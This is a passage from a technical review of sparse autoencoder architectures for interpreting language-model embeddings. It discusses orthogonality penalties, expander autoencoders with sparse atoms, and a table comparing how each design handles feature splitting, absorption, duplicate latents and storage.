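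*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead uses a penalty to push each latent's encoder row to be perpendicular to the atoms of other latents. This is meant to avoid several latents for the same concept, such as "dog". But the penalty does not prevent absorption. In the absorbed solution, the general latent can have encoder row g − s and atom g, while the specific latent has encoder row s and atom g + s. Each latent's row then has a dot product of zero with the other's atom, so absorption adds nothing to the penalty.

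### Storing fewer numbers

Expander autoencoders keep the number of latents but store far fewer values for each atom. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) gives each atom a fixed, randomly chosen set of coordinates that can be nonzero. Training changes only the values at those coordinates, and the encoder reuses them. The name comes from expander graphs, in which any small group of points on one side connects to many different points on the other. Similarly, a few active atoms should together cover many different coordinates, which makes their contributions easier to separate.

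For Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 2,048-dimensional embeddings, Mendoza-Smith allowed seven nonzero values per atom, which reduced the number of learned decoder values by a factor of 293. He then replaced the model's embeddings with reconstructions and measured how much prediction quality they recovered relative to replacing the embeddings with zeros. The expander autoencoder recovered 84% as much as a full dictionary.

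Control experiments suggest that varying the sets of coordinates matters, not just using fewer values. Part of the remaining gap came from the encoder, and orthogonal matching pursuit narrowed that gap. Sparse atoms also reduce the computation this algorithm needs, because each dot product involves only seven coordinates.

The method saves memory by storing fewer values for each atom, but it keeps the same number of latents and so does not remove redundant ones. The weight penalty, by contrast, eliminated about 90% of latents in Pythia-70M. Random sets of seven coordinates rarely overlap much, so nearly parallel atoms are unlikely, but several latents can still share one feature. They may have to do so more often than before, because an atom with seven nonzero values has a cosine of at most 0.06 with a direction spread evenly over 2,048 coordinates. If features usually spread over many coordinates,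 as O'Neill and colleagues suggest, these atoms can represent them only in combination.

### Which design treats which cost

The table includes both measured results and effects that follow from each design. "Distances" means distances between codes, compared without decoding them.

| Design | Distances | Splitting | Absorption | Duplicate latents | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | No | Reduced | Greatly reduced | Less similar atoms | No |
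| Distilled core | No | Not directly | Not directly | Smaller set to study, same width | No |
| Subspace-aware | Better for a feature held in one group | Reduced for curved features | Reduced | Fewer atoms per curved feature | No |
| Matching pursuit | Possibly worse | No | Avoided in a toy tree | Similar atoms rarely active together | No |
| Signed latents | Better for opposite inputs | Opposite pairs only | No | Opposite pairs only | Up to half |
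| Orthogonality penalty | Smaller overlaps | Discouraged | Discouraged if the penalty compares atoms | Discouraged | No |
| Expander | Not directly | No | No | Few parallel atoms, same number of latents | Greatly reduced |

None of these designs trains the codes to preserve distances in general. The contrastive training that improved search with sparse codes comes closer to doing so. It changes only the loss, so researchers could combine it with most of the designs in the table.

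These designs also still lose detail to sparsity. Matching pursuit can recover detail that a poor encoder loses, but it can't recover detail that no combination of k atoms can represent. All seven designs also require the researcher to choose the dictionary's width in advance, and none of them shows how many latents a given set of embeddings needs.
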